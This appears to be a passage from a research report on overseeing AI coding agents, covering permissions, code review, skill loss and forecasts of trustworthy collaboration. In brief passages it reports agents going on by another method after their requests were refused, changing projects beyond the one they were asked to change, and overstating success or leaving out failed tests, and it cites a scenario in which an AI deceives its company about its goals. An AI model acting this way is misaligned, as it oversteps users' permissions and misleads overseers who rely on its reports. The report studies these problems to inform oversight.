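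So far, the lighter review has not clearly let in more bugs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people. The agents' changes were about as likely or less likely to introduce bugs, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. But the agents had mostly done routine tasks, and the comparison can include only bugs that people have since found. A merge is also weak evidence of quality. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that who submitted a change was the dominant influence on whether the project merged it.

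Trust also affects which errors a reviewer looks for. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 of the 32 participants changed their criteria when code was labeled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI expected few logical errors and concentrated on style and quality, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. A reviewer who trusts AI too much may therefore read a change carefully and still miss its most serious fault.

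### Deciding what an agent may do

Developers also have to make decisions while an agent is working, because many agents ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Their stated rules are mostly stricter when an agent could do more harm. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment. When an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 77% looked at the request more closely. In addition, 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full administrator rights.

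They found it harder to keep paying attention. Only 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% approved them by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of a fast tool if it means clicking something every ten seconds. Another described letting the agent generate the code under a three-hour deadline, testing that it worked and shipping it unread.

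Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether people approve too much, because the approved requests may all have been harmless. They also describe a more informative experiment by Yan, which identified which actions were overreach. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the overreaching ones. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked even less overreach than approval of each action or automatic review by a model. Participants had set most of these rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them.

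Even a careful refusal may not have the intended effect. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another method. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between rejecting one action, such as opening a password file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password. They also recommend that permission requests show whether the user could undo the action.

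People also can't fully express what they mean through permissions. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. Tighter limits would have prevented this and would also reduce the number of requests, leaving people more attention for the ones that matter.

### Inspecting evidence instead of all the code

Because people cannot read everything that agents produce, Aleti and colleagues propose "evidence-centric inspection", in which a developer judges whether there is enough justification to rely on a change but may not read all of it. The developer would see whether the change meets the requirements, why the agent made its main decisions, what it assumed and where it was uncertain. Review would continue after release, with AI agents monitoring the running program and the team treating its code as provisional.

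The proposal comes from a vision paper with no data, and it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Under the proposal, trustworthiness would depend partly on what the system "chooses to reveal", which is a serious weakness if the agent selects its own evidence. Agents often overstate their success in their reports, and an agent could leave out a failed test. The most important evidence therefore has to come from sources the agent does not control.

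For the museum's endpoint, a reasonable set of evidence might be:

| What the team needs to know | Evidence | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The list shows what the public reads | A trial list from last month's log | The press office |
| The function counts correctly | A formal proof, or tests that the agent did not write | A proof checker or test server, after a developer has read the specification |
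| The agent changed nothing else | A log that the agent cannot edit | A program that reports any other changed file |
| The list exposes no names and no harmful code | Privacy and security tests | Someone responsible for visitors' data |
| The team can undo the change | A rehearsal on a copy of the website | The developer who will be on call |

Most of these checks take less time than reading all the code, and several don't require a programmer. The first two might be enough for an internal trial, but the museum's payment system would need all five and more.

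A team can test whether its evidence works by fully reviewing a random sample of the changes that passed. If 2% of those changes are faulty, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If the team finds no faults in a sample of 150, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, provided that its reviewers would recognise a fault. This takes a lot of careful reading, but the result can apply to thousands of similar changes. Few organisations collect even the simplest data on faults. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracked the defects that reach users.

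Monitoring after release is a weaker substitute. It can catch crashes, slow responses and unusual traffic, but it would probably not detect a logo at the top of the list. If ticket buyers' names are published in the list, restoring the old version does not make those names private again.

Reviewers who do read code need to know where to start. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a design, developed with Lund University, that would mark the risk of each part of a change. The design draws on sessions with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 professionals. The sessions and survey can show what reviewers want, but not whether the markings would help them catch more errors.

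### AI models as reviewers

AI reviewers can add capacity because they can read every line of every change. 47% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

A reviewer adds more when it makes different mistakes from the author and other reviewers. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 20% of errors. Two reviewers that miss errors independently will together miss only 4%. Two with exactly the same blind spots will together miss 20%, and adding ten more like them would not help.

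Real models fall between these extremes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Larger, more accurate models had more correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem. A reviewing model from a different company may still catch errors that the author's model would miss, but a team can't assume that it is independent.

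Multiple-choice questions are a poor stand-in for code review. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a more relevant study of tests written by models. The models' errors clustered around a few patterns, while people's were spread widely, and the tests mostly caught the kinds of errors that models make. But the paper found no study that directly tested for shared errors when one model writes code and another reviews it without any outside standard.

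AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models reject correct code and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags, so false alarms use up the human attention that AI review is supposed to save.

A specification written by people gives an AI reviewer something to check against besides its own judgment. *The Specification as Quality Gate* reports that in one company's live system, developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when it used such specifications. Adoption only measures how often developers accept suggestions, so the suggestions may not have been better. But a specification also lets the developer check whether a complaint is justified. Ordinary tests, fuzzing and proof checkers are also useful because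 they don't share a language model's blind spots.

AI review also leaves it unclear who is responsible. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those who responded, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. Kerner reports that CodeRabbit ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review but tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review then have to go through a human reviewer until their record improves. This is a reasonable form of calibrated trust, but it works only if defects are found and traced to the engineer who introduced them.

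### The skills that oversight needs

People need to understand an agent's work to supervise it well, and they may lose that understanding, or never acquire it, if the agent does the work for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. All completed two programming tasks, half of them with an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution, and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need when an agent's code fails.

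How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. Shen and Tamkin found the highest average score, 86%, among people who let the assistant write code and then worked to understand it. But the participants chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have asked more questions.

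Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (*(Im)Paired Programming*, 2026) found a similar effect with a coding agent. They had 54 students build a web game, either with an agent that edited their files or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent produced better games in less time but answered far fewer questions about their own code correctly. When all the students then had to extend their games without the agent, the agent group's advantage largely disappeared.

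Reading the agent's changes helped somewhat. Students who approved changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending another prompt. But each group had only six or seven students, and the careful ones already knew more about web programming. Even they understood their code less well than the average student who had used the chatbot. With the agent, novices made games as good as those of more skilled students, so an employer could not have told from the finished games who was able to review one.

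AI assistance can help or harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain was concentrated among people who asked for explanations, and most of it remained a week later. The review also cites trials with 1,222 people in total in which AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among those who asked for solutions.

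Evidence over several years is scarcer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI doing the work improved more slowly, except for those linked to teams for major international contests. People preparing for an exam they must take without AI may have more reason to use it as a tutor. These findings are only correlations, though, and no comparable study has followed professional reviewers.

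One reply to these worries is that engineers have relied for decades on compilers whose output they rarely read. Most programmers today could not write the machine instructions their compilers produce, yet they build far larger systems than programmers who could. On this view, reading code will become another specialist skill, and developers will work at a higher level. Shen and Tamkin partly agree, since they expect remembering syntax to matter less than high-level design.

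The comparison between compilers and agents fails in several ways. A programming language defines what a program means, and that definition is a standard for judging whether a compiler has translated the program correctly, but a request in English often has several possible meanings, and an agent has to choose one. A compiler also normally produces the same output from the same input, so one team's experience is useful to another, and a bug that affects thousands of users soon gets reported. An agent may make a mistake only once, in a single project, where nobody else would come across it.

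Compilers also left programmers with the source code, where they could read exactly what they had asked for. An agent writes that source code, so developers who stop reading it need some other precise statement of what the program does. The compiler comparison therefore works best where a team has a formal specification and a machine-checked proof that the code meets it, because developers then have about as little need to read the code as to read a compiler's output. Someone still has to understand the specification well enough to notice when it is wrong. Without a specification, if the press office says that the numbers look wrong, a developer who cannot read the museum's function can do little except ask the agent that wrote it.

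## Published estimates of how long it will take

Most published estimates put trustworthy human-AI collaboration in software development five to ten years after the time of writing, in the first half of the 2030s. One research agenda allows ten to fifteen years, which is the long end of the range. Most of the figures are their authors' judgments rather than results from a model of progress.

### The estimates side by side

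The longest estimate comes from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre that the US Department of Defense funds at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *SEI Asserts Bold Vision for Engineering Future Software Systems* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2021), software engineering may look more like a technical conversation between humans and computers "in as little as 10 to 15 years". Schmidt (2021) had presented the same roadmap four months earlier in *Research Agenda for Software Engineering*.

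Later estimates from universities are shorter. In *Automatic Programming*, Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024) describe how programmers will work in 2030 to 2035. In *The Future of AI-Driven Software Engineering*, Terragni, Vella and colleagues (2025) consider five to ten years a reasonable estimate for a close partnership between developers and AI. Brun and colleagues give the same range for software that comes with a proof of its correctness. Lo describes two phases but uses letters in place of numbers. Outside universities, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated in October 2025 that it would take about a decade for agents to work like employees.

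| Date | Source | Goal | Years | Calendar date | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | SEI agenda, as announced by Carnegie Mellon University | Software engineering as a technical conversation, with humans and computers as trustworthy collaborators | 10–15 | 2031–2036 | Interviews, workshops, literature review and future scenarios |
| 2023 | Lo | Better tools, then AI workmates with responsible autonomy | U, then w × U | None | Discussion at a conference |
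| 2024 | Lyu and colleagues | Mature automatic programming, with programmers as designers and quality checkers | 6–11 | 2030–2035 | None for the dates |
| 2025 | Terragni and colleagues | Partnership between developers and AI in every phase of development | 5–10 | 2030–2035 | Authors' belief |
| 2025 | Brun and colleagues | Automatically specified, written and proved software | 5–10 | 2030–2035 | Promising recent research on each part |
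| 2025 | Karpathy | Agents that work like employees | About 10 | About 2035 | Experience in the field |

Several of these years have already passed. The latest date in the table is just under ten years from December 2026, so an estimate of a decade or more from then is later than any of these sources give. The SEI's wording is compatible with a later date, because "in as little as" suggests an early date rather than the most likely one.

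### Different goals under similar dates

Three of the estimates point to 2030–2035, but for different achievements. Lyu and colleagues expect doubts about the quality of AI-written code to persist in those years. They expect programmers to design the structure of a program, leave most of the writing to models, and spend more time than before checking whether the result matches the intention. Developers who add AI-written code to an older program may have to contain it to limit the harm it can do. Lyu and colleagues expect trust to remain a problem even after AI can handle the scale of the work, so their paper does not forecast that assistants will be trustworthy by 2035.

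Terragni and colleagues envisage a partnership that goes further. Specialised agents handle requirements, design, code, tests and maintenance, and a coordinating program gives the developer a single interface to all of them. In the museum's case, an agent could question the press office, sketch the page and repair the endpoint when the log format changes. An engineer would watch the conversation with the press office or read it afterwards, and still review and maintain the code. Terragni and colleagues call AI "merely a tool" in the short and medium term and warn against relying on it too much. An assistant could meet their goal and still fall well short of a colleague who needs no close supervision.

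Brun and colleagues set a harder goal in one respect, because software would produce the specification, the code and the proof. But the three parts of their plan concern whether a program does what its users want. The plan does not cover an agent that exceeds its permissions while producing the program, and Brun and colleagues treat later changes to the program as a separate set of research problems.

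The SEI's goal is the widest, since AI assistance in development is only one of the six research areas in its roadmap. Others include software for quantum computers and platforms as large as social networks. On AI assistance, Schmidt lists open problems such as working out what users intend, generating a proof together with the code, and finding the roles in which AI can be "a trustworthy peer". In a neighbouring area, the roadmap sets a measurable target that the cost of assuring large systems should grow no faster than their size and the extent of the changes. The 10 to 15 years apply to the whole roadmap, so they do not show when the SEI expected the AI part to be finished.

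### Where the numbers come from

The SEI had the most thorough process. Its advisory board included people from Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Lockheed Martin, Boeing and DARPA, and the study team interviewed experts, held workshops, reviewed the literature and wrote future scenarios. This is a good way to find out which problems matter, but it is less clear that it helps estimate how long solving them will take. Schmidt gives the roadmap's period without a calculation. The team also finished a year before ChatGPT appeared, so its experts could not account for how quickly developers would adopt language models.

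Lo was more open about not knowing. The question of timing came up when Lo presented the paper at a software engineering conference in 2023, and Lo answered it in the published version with a formula. Within U years of 2023, today's tools would become "power tools" that work smoothly across many tasks but still need close supervision. Within w × U years of 2023, they would become workmates. If U were three, the power tools would arrive by 2026, and the workmates would arrive by 2029 if w were two or by 2038 if w were five.

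Lo gave a reason for leaving each letter open. For U, Lo compared coding tools with smartwatches, which took nearly half a century to develop from the crude models of 1976, and expected coding tools to improve much faster, but did not say how much faster. w depends on when someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and Lo noted that predictions for that ranged from a few years to several decades. The formula also assumes that tools become dependable before they become autonomous, but agents now carry out long tasks alone even though developers still have to check much of what they produce.

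Terragni and colleagues state their figure as a belief, in one sentence near the end of the paper, and call their vision ambitious. They wrote in December 2024 and warned that the tools they described might be out of date by publication. They also expected language models to reach a ceiling eventually, so they did not assume progress would continue at the same speed.

Brun and colleagues come closest to giving an argument for their estimate. They note that recent research shows promise in specification, code generation and proof, and infer that a system combining all three could work in five to ten years. But if each part had an independent 80% chance of being ready within ten years, the chance that all three would be ready would be 0.8³, or about 51%. The true figure is probably higher, because a better language model helps with every part. Even so, promising results in each part are weak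 evidence of how long it will take to combine them.

The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks. Five, ten and fifteen are round numbers, which people choose when they have a rough feeling rather than a measurement. Research agendas are also partly requests for support. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the SEI's study calls for continual investment, and Terragni and colleagues describe their paper as a call to arms. A goal five to fifteen years away is distant enough to need a research programme and near enough to interest funders. Authors with no clear idea of the date might well have chosen the same numbers, though this doesn't prove the numbers wrong.

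### Agendas that avoid a date

The August 2026 agenda by Burns and colleagues sets no target year for trustworthy AI-assisted development or for any of its nine recommendations. In the conclusion, they call it inherently challenging to foresee the future of a field whose technology and costs change so quickly. Yuriy Brun, the first author of one of the five-to-ten-year estimates, took part in the workshop that led to the agenda.

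AI can already flag anomalies in running software and suggest fixes, but Burns and colleagues say organisations will want much more reliability before they let agents rewrite and redeploy that software without human approval. A yearly survey could track how many organisations allow this and for which systems. It would measure only acceptance, but it would show whether agents are moving from suggesting fixes to deploying them without approval.

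In a second agenda, *A Research Roadmap for Augmenting Software Engineering Processes and Software Products*, Amalfitano, Metzger and colleagues (2025) make ten predictions for 2030, but none is that assistants will be trustworthy. They do predict that AI will write 70% of routine code without a human keystroke, that half of the 500 largest US companies will require a record of which code AI wrote, and that 60% of maintenance effort will go into understanding and improving AI-written code. They expect the maintenance work to follow a crisis in which poor AI-written code piles up, so developers in 2030 would still have good reason to check what AI writes.

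Amalfitano and colleagues offer no calculation for their percentages and say that they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help brainstorm the predictions. At least one prediction may come true early. They expect developers in 2030 to spend less than 20% of their time writing code from scratch. In JetBrains' survey of mid-2026, developers already attributed only about 27% of their code to themselves alone. That figure is a share of code rather than time, but it is close to the predicted one, with more than three years to go.

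The people behind these agendas also overlap. Abhik Roychoudhury co-wrote the paper by Lyu and colleagues and co-chaired the workshop that inspired the paper by Amalfitano and colleagues, so the mentions of 2030 in both should not count as two separate opinions.

### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy gave the best-known estimate in an October 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, saying it would take about ten years to develop agents that a company could employ as it would an employee or an intern. AI companies had been calling 2025 the year of agents, and Karpathy replied that this would be the decade of agents. Karpathy already used coding agents daily and found them impressive, but thought they lacked too many abilities to do such a job, including the ability to remember what someone had told them. Karpathy presented the number as an intuition, based on some 15 years in the field and on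 seeing how other people's predictions turned out.

Within three months, in January 2026, Karpathy wrote on X that his own code had gone in a few weeks from about 80% written by hand or with autocomplete to about 80% written by agents. In February, he added that coding agents had basically not worked before December and had basically worked since. This fits the jump in reliability that Ververs and colleagues place in November 2025.

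Karpathy gives no new date in either post for the agent that works like an employee. In the January post, he also complains that agents make wrong assumptions on the user's behalf and carry on without checking, much as a hasty junior developer might. An expert who watches an agent closely can get a lot of code from it long before anyone could leave it to handle a project alone. The posts are still a reason for caution about the October estimate, because Karpathy knew the tools as well as almost anyone and seems not to have expected so large a change so soon.

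### Shorter forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasters expect AI to match or overtake people within a few years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the US nonprofit AI Futures Project, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. It does the programming in AI research as well as the best human, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. In December 2025, the project changed its forecast for the full automation of coding to several years later, then moved it earlier again in spring 2026. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has for years estimated at least a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an AI that can do the intellectual tasks people can typically do.

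Unlike the research agendas, the AI Futures Project uses a model, and measurements of the task horizon are an important part of it. A simple version of the calculation shows why such forecasts give short timelines. Going from tasks of one work week (40 hours) to tasks of one work year (2,000 hours) takes about 5.6 doublings. METR found one doubling every 131 days from 2023 onwards, and at that rate the increase would take about two years. This estimate assumes that the trend continues, and it refers to a 50% success rate on tasks that are mostly easy to score.

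These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, while the research goal is to give people AI they have good reason to rely on. AI could reach the predicted capabilities without being trustworthy. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, the company gets its superhuman coder on time, but a later system deceives the company about its own goals.

The tasks also differ. A superhuman coder works inside an AI company, where the users are experts and can test many of the results with experiments. It may never have to work out what a non-expert user, such as a museum's press office, means by an ambiguous word like "reads". Minimal AGI is a lower bar for this purpose than it sounds, because it only has to match a typical person, who could not maintain a payment system.

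A forecast that AGI will arrive soon is still relevant to the longer estimates. Under Lo's formula, an early AGI means a small w, so anyone who agrees with Legg should expect the workmate sooner. Capable AI could also do much of the research on verification and oversight. But trustworthy collaboration arriving early would not imply that AGI is near, because a team can have good reason to rely on an assistant that falls short of AGI for a narrow, well-checked job.

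### What became of earlier programmes

In 1983, the software researchers Cordell Green, David Luckham, Robert Balzer, Thomas Cheatham and Charles Rich set themselves a similar goal in the *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant*, written for a US Air Force research centre. Their assistant would help with everything from requirements to maintenance, and would record each decision and the reason for it. When needs changed, developers would edit the specification, and the assistant would help derive the program again. The same year, Balzer, Cheatham and Green described this way of working in an article whose title named the decade they had in mind, *Software Technology in the 1990's*.

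The forecast was wrong, as the 1990s ended without such an assistant in general use. The Air Force programme did produce prototypes for separate activities and a demonstration that joined several of them. It also succeeded as a research field, and its annual meeting grew into the main conference on automated software engineering, which still takes place. Part of the original request remains unmet more than 40 years later, and Burns and colleagues again ask for tools that record such decisions and reasons.

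In 2003, the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed a verifying compiler as a grand challenge for the field. It would prove a program correct as well as translate it. Hoare, Jayadev Misra, Gary Leavens and Natarajan Shankar later proposed a wider fifteen-year international project, the Verified Software Initiative. They published its manifesto in 2009, so the project would have been due to end by 2024 even if it started only that year.

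This programme came closer. By the end of its fifteen years, in 2024, researchers had verified the CompCert compiler and the seL4 microkernel, and a developer using Dafny could get much of what Hoare described for small programs. But in 2025, Brun and colleagues wrote that full formal methods were not yet commonplace in everyday software development. The rapid gains came in 2025 and 2026, when language models began to write the proofs. Neither programme's plans had included anything like these models.

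Two programmes are a small sample, and people remember them partly because they aimed so high, but they show that capable researchers in this field can underestimate the time needed by decades. Researchers can also overestimate it. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues thought it possible by 2030 to combine writing code from ordinary language with AI that improves programs by itself. They had just reported that a model trained for SWE-bench could resolve only the simplest problems. Coding agents do both in 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed the projects' own tests on 85% of the 500 SWE-bench problems that Ma and colleagues gave it.

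## Why a decade or more: the argument tested

None of the authors who expect trustworthy collaboration to take a decade or more gives a full argument for that figure. A strong case for it would rest on five premises:

1. Each further "nine" of reliability, as from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, costs about as much as the last.
2. People cannot automate checking as fast as they automate writing.
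3. Intent has to come from people, who are slow and change their minds.
4. Trust needs a track record, but companies replace their models every few months.
5. Liability rules, certification, training and habits change slowly.

Any one of the five premises could delay the goal even if the other four were false, because a trustworthy assistant has to meet several requirements at once. But a premise can be true without implying a ten-year delay. The delays can also overlap, since regulators can revise a standard while engineers improve the models, so adding the delays together would overstate the wait.

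### The march of nines

Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, calls the slow gain in reliability a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a product that works 99% of the time has two. In the October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that every nine takes the same amount of work and that Tesla got through two or three of them in about five years. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself in 1986. In about 2014, an early Waymo car took Karpathy around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought the product was close. Eleven years later, Waymo still had few cars on the road, and people in remote centres helped them.

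Karpathy expects production software to need many nines of reliability because one mistake can do enormous harm, such as leaking millions of people's Social Security numbers. The argument does not apply to "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program to an AI and hardly looks at the code.

Patel objected that much of the work on self-driving went into perception and common sense, which language models already have. Giving a model a new kind of work might then be like sending a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. A car also has to react at once, which limits the size of its model, while a coding agent can respond more slowly. Karpathy replied that language models still have many gaps and that software engineering covers far more situations than driving.

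Even if Karpathy is right that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, each may take less time than the last, because AI companies put in more work every year. Estimating how many years the nines will take requires a rate of progress.

### Extending METR's trend

METR tracks how fast AI task horizons are growing, but only at success rates of 50% and 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives a way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, as the paper assumes, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

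Suppose a team wants an agent to complete a full working day's task, eight hours of skilled human work, 99% of the time. The 50% horizon it needs is

8 / log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 552 hours

From a horizon of 16 hours, that is a 34.5-fold increase, or 5.1 doublings, which take about 18 months at 3.6 months each. For 99.9%, the agent needs a 50% horizon of about 5,540 hours, which takes 8.4 doublings, or about 30 months. Sixteen hours is a cautious starting point because it is the most that METR's earlier tasks could measure reliably. Starting from the work-week horizon that recent models reportedly reach would shorten both estimates by almost five months.

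Each additional nine of reliability takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon, because 3.3 doublings multiply it by ten. This is consistent with Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work. However, each nine takes one year on METR's recent trend, while at Tesla it took roughly two.

Slower doubling raises the price in proportion:

| Doubling time | 99% success | 99.9% success | 99.99% success |
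|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 7 months | 3.0 years | 4.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 12 months | 5.1 years | 8.4 years | 11.8 years |

METR originally estimated that AI's time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For 99.9% reliability to take a decade, the horizon would have to double only every 14 months, half as fast.

### Where the extrapolation may fail

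Ord has since dropped the assumption of constant risk. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later conclusion that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Falling risk lengthens the forecast. Suppose one agent has constant risk and another has falling risk, and both succeed half the time on 16-hour tasks. The agent with falling risk makes more of its fatal mistakes early, so it does worse on shorter tasks. Analysts have described this fall with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 for constant risk and lower for falling risk, and found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. With those values, the forecast time to reach 99% success on tasks that take a working day rises from 18 months to between 21 and 33, and the time to reach 99.9% rises from 30 months to between 34 and 53.

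Zhao shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot settle how risk changes within a task. A model's risk of failure may stay constant throughout each task but be higher on tasks that suit it badly. The model then fails most of those tasks even when they are short, which makes the average curve look as if risk falls during a task. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that compared the task length at which a single run has a 50% chance of success with the length at which four runs in a row have a 50% chance of all succeeding. The length for four runs was only about 2.3 times shorter. It would be four times shorter if risk were constant and tasks of the same length were equally hard. Zhao's own analysis found no model for which the data clearly supported a falling risk within tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that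 risk rises during long runs, and advises companies to plan for less than the constant-risk estimate.

If failures cluster in certain tasks, the average success rate is harder to raise, because once a model has mastered the tasks that suit it, its remaining failures are on tasks it cannot do at all.

The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data. A horizon of 5,540 hours is nearly three years of full-time work, and hardly any single task is that long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that people can split a month's work into pieces much more easily than an hour's, so agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size moving, and their measured horizon could then rise sharply. But a company that coordinates many agents well could complete half of its year-long projects without making each day's work more reliable, and the formula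 would wrongly count the longer horizon as a gain in reliability.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Recent growth in the horizon has mostly been outside that range, which is mildly reassuring, but the tasks don't measure difficulty at hundreds of hours.

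Rare errors are the least certain part of the argument. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207, which is some evidence that reliability improves with capability. But an agent with 99.9% success fails 200 times less often than one with 80%. Training can correct frequent failures, but a failure that occurs once in a thousand tasks provides little training signal, particularly if the program keeps working.

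### The same calculation on messy work

The strongest support for slow progress comes from success rates reported by OpenAI. Under the constant-risk formula, the rates for tasks of two to four hours imply that the 50% horizon rose from 1.4 to 2.7 hours between March and October 2026, a doubling time of 7.6 months. The rates for tasks of four to eight hours imply a doubling time of 7.3 months. Both are about twice METR's recent figure of 3.6 months.

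If the length of task that agents can complete starts at 2.7 hours and doubles every 7.5 months, they would complete a working day's task 99% of the time in 4.8 years and 99.9% of the time in 6.9 years. Naam estimates a lower starting point from OpenAI's data, 16 minutes at 80% success, which gives 5.9 and 7.9 years. Reaching 99.99% would take 9 years from the first starting point and 10 from the second. Each additional nine of reliability takes about two years, much as it did at Tesla.

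These results are close to the published estimates of five to ten years, but the results rest on one company's estimates for two dates. Researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. The hours are also estimated for people who know the project, so eight hours is a harder target here than on METR's scale.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI recently. In January 2026, Cotra's middle estimate for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after one model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra called that estimate much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours. If the reported work week is right, the January estimate was too low and the March one too high. A five-year forecast deserves at least as much doubt as these one-year forecasts.

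### Whether checking can keep up

AI improves fastest where a program can score the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that work whose correctness is harder to check may not have sped up as much. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* makes the same point about month-long tasks. Its author expects models to complete half of them within five years if a test oracle can check the results, but real software work often has no test oracle.

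If that is right, models will produce more and more work that only people can judge, and the gap will grow. This is the best support for the premise about checking.

The main objection is that much of the work of checking code has been automated at least as fast as writing it. A few years ago, language models could prove only simple programs correct, but in 2026 they verified an operating system kernel under expert guidance. Marcus, who doubts that language models alone will become reliable, attributes much of their recent progress to the tools around them, including code interpreters and verification. Better checking therefore also helps models write better code.

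Both sides are right about different kinds of checking. Verification is becoming automatic much faster than validation or the judgment of a design.

A team can also keep up without automating all its checking. Suppose agents increase its code output eightfold, roughly the increase Anthropic reports. If machines can fully check nine in ten changes, people have 20% fewer changes to judge than before, but if machines can fully check only half, people have four times as many. The team then has to find out which changes a machine can safely approve, which is easier for a well-specified counting function than for a new booking system.

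Nobody has measured how fast AI judgment of software improves over several years, so we can't derive a date from the premise. It supports expecting a long wait for assistants that can judge designs on their own, but not a ten-year wait for ordinary teams that check the routine part of the work by machine and the rest by hand.

### Slow people and slow research

Evidence that agents handle intent badly is strong, and no improvement in models will make a press office answer its email faster.

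But this premise treats the length of a project as if it were the length of the research. If the office takes a week to decide whether crawlers count as readers, the endpoint arrives a week later, even with an excellent human developer, and nobody would call that developer untrustworthy for waiting. Researchers need to produce an assistant that asks the right questions and waits for the answers when they matter. The evidence so far suggests that this can improve quickly, because newer models improved a great deal when they were instructed to ask.

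A better version of the premise is that some mistakes about intent take a long time to appear. A developer may learn only after a year that the design of a booking system made the next change difficult. If training had to wait a year for such feedback, five rounds of improvement would take five years, however fast the computers were. Simulated users shorten the wait but may not behave like real ones. Old project records help more because they contain years of requests and what people later changed, though they rarely include the conversations in which people explained why.

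This problem affects all software, including low-stakes software. Any estimate of how many years it adds is a guess. It probably adds little time for small programs, because people can look at a prototype the same day and say what is wrong.

### How long a track record takes

Suppose an assistant fails on a share p of its tasks, independently each time. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that its failure rate is below p, a team needs enough failure-free trials that a rate of p would produce such a record at most 5% of the time:

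(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last column of the table assumes that a person spends one hour checking each result and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Human checking time |
|---|---|---|
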